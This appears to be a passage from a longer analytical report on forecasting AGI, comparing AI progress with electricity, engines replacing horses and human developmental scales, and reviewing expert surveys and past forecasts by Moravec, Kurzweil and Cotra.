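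Wright's and Fermi's forecasts are famous partly because they were so wrong, and it is easy to find experts who were too optimistic instead. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed 46 years ago. Together, these examples are good evidence that experts can't see the remaining distance, but they don't show that it is usually shorter than experts think.

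### Rolling a die

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay models this kind of ignorance as rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, including the one that lands on 1, the expected number of rolls remaining is 20. At one roll a year, the chance of success is about 10% within 2 years, 50% within 14 and 90% within 45.

Suppose AGI arrives when a die, rolled once a year, lands on one particular number. AI researchers don't know how many sides the die has. If it is equally likely to have 6, 20 or 200, there is about a 28% chance of success within five years and about the same chance that it takes more than fifty. Someone who doesn't know the distance should therefore take both possibilities seriously. "We don't know what is missing" is an equally good objection to confident forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2028 and that it won't arrive before 2060.

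Speed still matters when the distance is unknown. Rolling the die twice a year instead of once would roughly halve the waiting times, whatever the number of sides. If more money, more researchers and help from AI itself are letting the field try ideas faster, AGI should come sooner, even if nobody can say when.

To justify a narrower range, a forecaster needs evidence about particular obstacles. Some skeptics list unsolved problems, such as planning complex tasks, learning from video and working reliably, and argue that researchers are unlikely to solve them all within a decade. Such a list is more useful than an appeal to unknown difficulties because researchers can check each item as AI improves. Yudkowsky asked the panel for the same kind of commitment over two years. People who expect AGI soon could answer the reverse question by naming the most impressive thing they are confident AI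 will do in that time.

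## AI as electricity, or as the engine that replaced the horse

Most of the comparisons so far concern when AI will be able to do something. People also compare AI to older technologies to predict how long a new ability will take to change how people work, and that can take much longer. The two best-known of these comparisons suggest very different outcomes. Electric motors took decades to transform factories, which still needed workers afterwards. Engines took even longer to affect horses, but then replaced nearly all of them.

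### Forty years in the factory

In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, explained this by comparing computers to electricity, which would have disappointed an observer in 1900 too. The light bulb was two decades old by then, but only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factories were just as slow:

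| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1884 | First use in a factory |
| 1899 | Less than 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay in productivity gains from electricity largely to old factories that still worked. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines, which gained them little. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-story buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and firms could change one department without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and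 many firms didn't build one until the 1920s.

Productivity grew faster after the factory buildings changed. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year, or at most 35% in total. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by 76%.

Electricity was only one of the causes. Utility power became much cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise industrial wages by 50 to 70% relative to prices, which gave employers a reason to use labor better. The 40-year delay therefore depended partly on events unrelated to motors, and there is no reason for AI to repeat it exactly. Steam took even longer to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in IMF (2025), found that the gains came only after 1830, more than a century after the first steam engines. Electrification, the standard example of slow adoption,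 was fast for its time. Devine (1983) calls the switch from steam to electric motors perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use.

### Four stages

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they expect changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They mean that AI will spread the way earlier powerful technologies did, with the largest effects taking decades, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes. They divide the process into four stages:

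1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies turn the models into products, such as programming agents.
3. People try the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organizations, laws and jobs change to make full use of them.

The fourth stage is the slowest. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the transcript of a July keynote at ICML, a major machine learning conference, Narayanan says this stage has not really started even in software, where people adopted AI early. He speculates that every team might eventually have its own custom software, and that software companies might no longer be necessary. He also criticizes the idea of AI as a "drop-in" remote worker by comparing it to the factories, whose owners tried to swap electricity for steam in the same way and failed.

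This forecast doesn't require AI progress to slow down. A 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology says readers shouldn't adopt the view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. The guide also distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to a product, from diffusion, which is how much they use it and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but almost a year after it offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

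*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, makes the same point about work. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI in 2025 is where electric motors were in 1899, and spreads as fast as they did, it would reach half of working hours in about 2045. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds instead to the first factory motor in 1884, AI would get there at that speed in about 2057. Narayanan and Kapoor don't give either date.

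AI has an obvious advantage over electricity because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now accept that instant access is a real difference, but they think it removes only one of many delays. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and courts, which have to change their rules as well as their tools, but less convincing for new companies. Much of electricity's delay came from old buildings, and a company that organizes itself around AI from the start has nothing to rebuild.

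### What a laboratory can't change

Narayanan says in the keynote that his framework holds unless something breaks the historical pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. Electricity had no equivalent, because motors didn't design better motors. Economists distinguish general-purpose technologies, such as the dynamo, from inventions that speed up research itself, such as the compound microscope, and AI may be both.

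Even so, he denies that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks people wrongly treat four things as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from far away but must tell apart as they get closer. An AI that improves itself overnight would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

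Economic transformation may not need better models. Narayanan agrees with people who say that AGI is already here, in the sense that today's models could transform the economy once people solve the problems of reliability, regulation and integration. He expects that to take a couple of decades.

Many jobs have no equivalent of clinical trials, though. Part of Narayanan's forecast also depends on what people decide. He thinks it would be dystopian for AI to own companies and hire and fire people, even if the AI were well behaved, and he wants laws and policies to prevent it. He and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Their forecast would be less likely to come true if governments didn't adopt such policies.

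*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't a reason to expect faster adoption. The history of the horse provides a better reason.

### Steady engines, sudden unemployment

Andy Jones, one of Anthropic's first researchers, published a short essay, *Horses*, in December 2025. He writes that engines appeared around 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, or 38-fold in total. For most of that time, this made no difference to horses. Although engines improved steadily, they became able to replace horses suddenly. The United States still had 25 million horses in 1920, but about 93% of them were gone within a few decades.

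Horses in England kept working long after steam power arrived. Railways took over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove machinery, but horses still plowed fields, pulled canal boats and hauled wagons short distances. The number of working horses peaked in 1901, at 3.25 million. Then the internal combustion engine took over the short trips and the plowing, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left.

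Jones's second example is chess, in which computers gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. He says that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. Under the standard rating formula,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

a 90% score requires a lead of about 380 points. Going from 380 points ahead to 380 behind takes about 15 years at 50 points a year, so Jones makes the change look somewhat faster than his own rate implies. It is still quick compared with the decades in which computers were no threat to grandmasters.

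Jones's third example is his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. At the end of the year, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, people were getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades that horses had, but he expects much less.

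Conditions were close to ideal for fast adoption. The employees worked at an AI company, the answers were text, and a new employee who got a bad answer could ask a colleague. Jones also acknowledges that answering questions was only part of his job. But nobody had to redesign the office first, so the long delay in factories doesn't apply to every kind of work.

### Complement or substitute

The two comparisons differ mainly over whether AI is a complement to human labor, making people's work more valuable, or a substitute, doing the work instead. Suppose that AI makes each worker *k* times as productive, that prices fall in proportion, and that every unit of output still needs some human work. The number of jobs then changes by a factor of

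*k*^(*e* − 1)

where *e* is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If workers become ten times as productive:

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About a third as many |
| 1 | The same number |
| 1.5 | About three times as many |

AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* uses this reasoning to explain why machines eliminated most farm jobs but not programming jobs. People can eat only so much more when food gets cheaper, but nobody has found a limit to the demand for software. Narayanan's other examples include bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines made branches cheaper to open, and radiologists, whose employment has grown since 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them because deep learning would outperform them within five years.

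The formula fails for horses because growing demand protects workers only as long as the work still needs them. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but engines met it instead of horses. People would have hired the remaining horses only at a price too low to cover their feed. The same thing happened on a small scale in Jones's office, where the number of questions rose more than sevenfold and people answered far fewer of them.

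Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will. They divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that the engineers understand and can answer for. AI has sped up the writing but not the other two parts. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of software. If writing became eight times as fast and everything else stayed the same, that result implies that writing had been about 26% of the work:

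1 ÷ (0.74 + 0.26 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.3

This small share matters when reading the figures AI companies publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and its October securities filing puts the increase since 2024 at more than 45-fold. On this model, going from eight to 45 times as much code would add less than 5% to what the engineers deliver.

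METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That is hard to reconcile with this model, because faster writing alone couldn't account for it. AI may also have begun to help with deciding and checking. Research also differs from shipping software because AI can run many experiments that people would never have had time for.

People also disagree about whether AI can do the work of its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent might study how a company works, write the software to connect its systems, and train the staff. In 2025 people were still doing much of this work, and OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. The more of it AI can do, the less electricity's timetable applies. But AI can't accept legal liability or change a licensing law, so delays caused by liability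 and licensing would remain however capable it became.

### What employers have done so far

The best 2026 evidence on jobs comes from software, where AI is strong and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years at that rate, there would be about 9% fewer jobs than there would have been without AI. The economists couldn't count people who left to work for themselves, so the true loss may be smaller.

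AI has had much less visible effect on layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to say whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had already introduced. These figures are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass layoffs, but weaker evidence about its total effect on employment, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, companies mostly respond to better technology by hiring more slowly.

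Narayanan's team also found a technical reason for slow adoption. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks. But if it fails at any task 30% of the time, someone has to check all its work.

None of this rules out the horse comparison, under which employment would also look healthy until shortly before it collapsed. England had more working horses in 1901 than ever before. The parts of a job that still need people would provide better evidence. If software releases begin to rise as fast as lines of code, and companies produce more software with fewer engineers, AI is becoming a substitute for them. If AI can reliably do all three parts of the work and engineers' employment still grows for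 years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about something more important than the technology's current limits.

The speed of adoption outside AI companies is another test. Jones's view would gain support if hospitals, insurers and builders put new AI capabilities into routine use within months, and Narayanan's would if they kept taking years. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his mind. Patel complained in November 2026 that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor, which suggests that he didn't have such an assistant.

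## Whether a human scale can locate a machine

School grades, job titles and ages work as scales for people because human abilities tend to rise together. Anyone who uses such a scale to describe AI progress assumes that machines' abilities do too.

Psychologists have measured this tendency in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between scores on different mental tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts another perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other. At 0.5, people who score higher than 84% of the population on one test will typically score higher than about 69% on another.

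That is only a moderate link. Much of what an employer can infer from a physics degree comes instead from the many abilities that almost everyone has. A physicist can count the mugs on a table and put one in a dishwasher, and employers don't check this because people without physics degrees can do it too. If a machine lacks these common abilities, its exam results are a much weaker guide to what else it can do.

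### The smart high-schooler, two years on

Within two months of Aschenbrenner's description of GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that competent high-schoolers can drive, do arithmetic with long numbers and serve a car dealership's customers without causing a disaster that goes viral. If GPT-4 were as smart as they are, he argued, it would already be doing much more of this work. Hardly any high-schoolers would suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue, but few can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, so the mismatch ran both ways.

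Kannegieter backed this up with test results. GPT-4 never got more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that avoid language, the best AI score in July 2024 was 43%, while people averaged 84%. Models that had learned that A is B often couldn't work out that B is A. He concluded that language models match patterns without learning the underlying rules, and that they can't reason.

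Most of these examples have aged badly:

- **Arithmetic.** Long sums stopped being much of an obstacle once models could write out their steps or run a short program.
- **Puzzles.** With its adapter, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, a later and quite different test in the ARC series. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it also needed about half as many actions per level as people did. The test's organizers warned that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.
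- **Reasoning.** The Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's agents solved in September 2026, known as Navier–Stokes, concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is hard to see how they could have solved it without reasoning in some useful sense.

Whether AI matches a high-schooler at driving is less clear. Superinteressante's *ChatGPT aprende a dirigir carro* describes an experiment in which three programmers connected GPT-6 Astra to a Toyota Corolla's computer and asked it to steer around a small course of cones in a parking lot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded after a few attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 didn't get past halfway. Driverless taxis do far better, but they rely on systems built for driving, and the comparison is with a single high-schooler who can both drive and do homework.

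Kannegieter had allowed that all of these problems could be solved, given new tools and more time. Solving them took about two years, less than his essay would lead a reader to expect. His more general points have held up much better than these examples. He argued that models' strengths and weaknesses are so unlike people's that putting models and people on one axis hides the models' weaknesses. He stressed reliability in particular, noting that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was right 90% of the time.

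### Easy questions

Researchers call this pattern uneven, "jagged" or "spiky" capabilities. The most direct test of it is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google whose title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. Its questions are new but modeled on AI blunders that people had shared on social media. Each question had to be easy to explain and easy for a non-expert to answer, and a failure had to look absurd. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

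The finished exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each gave at least one right answer in every family. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged only 85.8%.

Repetition explains some of that drop. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). People also slip when they answer hundreds of easy questions. The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for weak spots and kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

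The source of the wrong answers matters more than their number. Visual perception accounted for 73% of them, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate vision test, found something similar with harder material. Models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall scores rose. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the test's 21 abilities but trailed another model at perceiving color.

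A teacher would find this profile baffling in a student, but it is less surprising in a system that learned mostly from text and then practiced heavily on problems with checkable answers, much as Sutskever's student spent 10,000 hours preparing for contests.

Small changes to a question can also expose differences between people and models. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell describes a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made several models do dramatically worse. Those models were older, so this weakness may be gone. Mitchell's broader point is that exams for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorized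 much of the internet. A bar exam mark can therefore predict a law graduate's performance without predicting that of a model with the same mark.

### Piano, abacus, laundry

The unevenness is starker in physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

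GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 episodes, the models got a total of five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

These results come from a simulation, and a robot with software made for laundry would presumably do better. Even so, Astra's abilities don't follow the order in which children develop theirs. Children can put clothes into a machine years before they can read a melody, so a developmental scale would place Astra at two very different ages.

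People are poor judges of which physical feats should impress them, as Moravec noticed decades ago. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. A year earlier, the fastest robot had needed more than 20 seconds. Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in the same article that picking up a Coke can is "very, very difficult" for a robot, though a record sprint would be good evidence that a person could do it.

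Averaging the ages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has the mathematics of a 40-year-old expert and the visual counting of a 5-year-old. Its average age is 22.5, but no 22-year-old has that mix of skills. Suppose also that both skills gain 2 years of age per calendar year. If AGI means an average age of 35, it arrives in about 6 years. If AGI means at least 35 in every skill, it takes 15 years, because counting has 30 years of age to gain. Two forecasters who agree on the system's skills and rate of progress can therefore give different dates because one uses the average age and the other uses the lowest.

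### A common factor

However, there is also good evidence that AI abilities are related, since a model's score on one benchmark helps predict its score on others. Several groups have tested this with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. Researchers examine how scores on many tests vary together and find the smallest number of underlying abilities, or factors, that could account for the pattern.

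The first such study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, slightly higher than in people. But the data were best fitted by three factors (comprehension, reasoning and predicting text), which together explained 82% of the variation. The paper concludes that models' capabilities are "not monolithic", though it acknowledges that the sample was small and the fit somewhat poor.

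Larger samples have made the common factor look stronger. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests, and found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation was 0.73, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50%, so one result on these tests predicts others better for machines than for people.

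This is why Epoch AI can publish a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and why METR could use such an index to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. A single scale works quite well for judging whether one model is better than another or whether improvement has sped up.

It is less clear that the common factor resembles human intelligence. Among children from 4 to 16, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, so the correlation doesn't show that tall people know more words. Similarly, models differ in size, age and budget, and newer, bigger models tend to do better at everything. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, size was clearly related to all three factors. But further training to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse text prediction, so one ability can improve while another declines when developers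 change something other than scale. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or mostly achievement, meaning expertise in what the tests cover.

The result also depends on which tests were used. The 12 tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics in text, so they couldn't reveal a weakness in vision. The 2026 analysis presents its strong result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

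### Why a ranking has no place for a person

Even a perfect common factor among models wouldn't put them on a human scale. Here are invented scores for three models and a person:

| | Mathematics | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 20 |
| Person | 20 | 98 |

Each step from one model to the next adds 15 points in mathematics and 5 in counting. The correlation between the two scores across the models is therefore 1, and a single factor explains all the differences between them. But the person doesn't fit on the same scale, because their mathematics score puts them nearly three steps below Model A and their counting score puts them nearly sixteen steps above Model C. A correlation depends only on how scores vary among the models, so it would be the same whether all three were bad or good at counting.

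Someone could still give people the same tests and mark their average on the index, but where it fell would depend on the mix of tests. People would average about 28, below every model, on nine mathematics tests and one counting test, but about 90, far above every model, on nine counting tests and one mathematics test.

This happens with real benchmarks, even when only machines compete. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly topped RoboDojo, a set of 42 robot tasks. It did very well on tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. A couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model first.

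*CogGym* (2026) reruns published psychology experiments on AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match human responses on the same experiments and miss on the same ones, so the ranking of models was fairly stable. But all the leading models agreed with people far less than people agree with one another. The benchmark measures resemblance to people rather than ability, and a system can be better than people without resembling them. But giving a model a human age or grade implies that it resembles people at that level.

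### People are uneven too

The economist Noah Smith replies that critics are holding AI to a standard that people don't meet. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and that his rabbit is much better than he is at telling sounds apart, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent. He calls people "jagged general intelligences as well". As an individual example, he says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but he expects Tao's advice on where to get lunch to sound like any fairly smart person's.

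Smith is right that a few odd failures don't show that AI is unintelligent or harmless. Humans took over the planet without beating every animal at everything, and AI might not need to beat people at everything either. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher quoted by NDTV, calls AI capabilities "spiky" but still thinks superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away. Turner thinks persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity matter most for whether an AI system could act against people's intentions.

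But Smith's reply defends AI better than it defends the human scale. Nobody assigns a chimpanzee a human age and uses it to predict when the chimpanzee will reach later human stages, because its abilities come in a different mixture. Tao's unevenness also differs from a model's, since he can still choose lunch even if he is only ordinary at it. Most people share a basic level of competence however much their talents vary, while a model can far exceed the best people at one skill and do worse than a small child at another.

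### A test of the scale

Researchers could test whether a human scale works for machines by checking how well it predicts their performance. They would give a few hundred people and a range of AI models the same large set of tasks, including easy ones that exams leave out. They would use half of the tasks to assign each person and model a grade, with people's results setting the scale, and then predict performance on the other half from the grade alone. If the predictions were about as accurate for models as for people, a label like "graduate student" would mean roughly the same thing for both. If they were much less accurate for models, the label would only summarize a model's results on the tests used to grade it.

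The results so far suggest that the predictions would do reasonably well within text, mathematics and programming, but badly when extended to vision and physical work. That division may not last. On Humanity's First Exam, the share of question families that models answered consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so the best models already avoid most of the failures that weaker ones still have. If easy failures keep disappearing as overall scores rise, the lack of a proper human grade will matter less, because a system that is at least as good as people at everything is AGI, whatever human age it is compared to. Counting in *HumanSightBench*, however, stayed poor while the overall scores improved. A forecaster who relies on a human scale should therefore check whether the weakest skill the milestone requires is improving.

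## How comparisons shape forecasts and how those forecasts turned out

Describing a milestone in two ways that mean nearly the same thing can produce forecasts decades apart. The clearest evidence comes from AI researchers.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The organizers asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called high-level machine intelligence. They asked the others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labor. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, compare the medians with those from the previous year:

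| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The researchers predicted that full automation of occupations would come 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, but it should come no later. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, including a surgeon's. Full automation should perhaps even come a little sooner, because some tasks belong to no occupation.

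Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as needing economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the later dates for occupations, but both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The dates more likely differ because the respondents had different things in mind. Those who answered about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured that job will probably give a later date than someone who pictures a machine working through a list of tasks.

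Even with a single definition, the way the organizers asked the question changed the answer by 10 to 15 years. People give earlier dates when asked for the year the chance reaches 50% than when asked for the chance by a certain year.

Comparing AI to a student draws attention to tasks, such as exam questions, while comparing it to an employee draws attention to whole jobs. The survey didn't test these analogies directly, but experts can disagree with one another by 69 years over the difference between tasks and jobs, so a general audience probably can too.

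### Three futures for 2030

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to consider three scenarios for the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, book a family vacation, and make a three-minute song as good as a major record label's. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures by itself. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

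Critics objected that the "slow" scenario wasn't actually slow. None of the three options described a 2030 much like 2025, and calling this one "slow" implied that AI completing half of all eight-hour programming jobs was the least respondents should expect. A co-author of the report replied that the institute had asked for the best match, so respondents who expected even less could still pick "slow", and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

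The critics had a stronger objection to the percentages. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario most closely mirrored reality, not how likely each scenario was. The two can be quite different. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

One panelist might see a 30% chance that everyone will call progress slow and a 70% chance that no one will. Another might be sure that progress will be mixed and that 30% of the panel will call it slow. Both could answer 30%, though they expect very different futures. The institute accepted this point and rewrote its report in December 2025 to describe the answers as predicted shares.

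Four years before the deadline, AI progress already fits the scenarios badly. AI has passed the slow scenario in mathematics, where it has solved major open problems, but household robots still fall short of it. In 2030, panelists may have to choose between scenarios that each describe only some abilities correctly.

An earlier survey by the institute found a far larger effect. Respondents gave a median of 5% when asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. When asked for it as "1 in" some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The defender of the scenarios argued that this was a problem with measuring very small probabilities. That seems right, and the median date for AGI probably depends much less on how the question is asked.

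### Which past to count

People who forecast by comparison often start with a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and ask how long those took. Their choice of class can determine the forecast before anyone looks at the technology.

An old rule of probability, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, makes this easy to see. If people have tried something for *n* years without success, and nobody knows anything else about it, then

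chance of success within *m* more years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Suppose that AGI has not yet arrived. The result depends on when the trying began:

| What counts as trying | Years without success | Chance within 10 years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research since 1956 | 70 | 12% | 2097 |
| Deep learning since 2012 | 14 | 40% | 2041 |
| Large language models since GPT-2, 2019 | 7 | 56% | 2034 |

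All three rows describe the same history. Someone who thinks today's methods are a fresh start will prefer the last row, and someone who thinks they are the latest of many fashions will prefer the first. The rule ignores all evidence of progress, so it is a poor way to forecast. It also gives no way to choose between the rows, and anyone who says that AI will take as long as electricity or flight did faces the same difficulty.

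### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec made two kinds of prediction, with very different results. By his figures, a personal computer would match the brain's 10¹⁴ instructions a second between 2019 and 2039. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Those operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but his hardware forecast was very good.

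Robots have advanced more slowly than Moravec forecast. He expected a machine with a lizard's brainpower to be doing simple chores by 2010, but by then people could buy a robot vacuum cleaner and nothing that could do a variety of chores. Even the guppy, one step lower on his scale, could find its way reliably around unfamiliar places. Brooks, who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, wrote in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet shown a robot in a laboratory that could get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps.

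Moravec's forecast based on the trend in chips succeeded, but the one based on a comparison with animals did not. Hardware that should have been enough for a lizard's skills, according to that comparison, did not produce them.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too high. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2023. In 2025, at the price of that same Nvidia card, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³, or 1/400 as much. Closing that gap would take 8.6 doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling every two years. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use would narrow the gap considerably.

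Kurzweil's best-known forecast about AI, that a machine would pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029, looks much more reasonable than it did when he made it. If it comes true, little of the credit should go to his chart comparing computers with brains, because developers got around the shortage of cheap computing by spending billions of dollars on big computers, which the chart didn't account for.

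### The number that sank biological anchors

Alexander judged Cotra's 2052 median for transformative AI about twenty years too late, and he attributes the error to the estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. But in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he writes that the anchors fit both how much AI has improved since 2020 and how much further it feels like it has to go.

Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years works out at 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.5. Over five years, her assumption gives a gain of 3 to 6 times, and Epoch AI's gives about 300 times. In the simplified calculation used earlier for the neural network anchors, effective compute grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in total. Replacing only the part due to algorithms raises this to about 0.9:

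| Anchor | Operations needed | Date at 0.5 a year | Date at 0.9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2036 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2043 | 2033 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2050 | 2037 |

One corrected number brings the medium anchor forward by ten years without any change to the biology.

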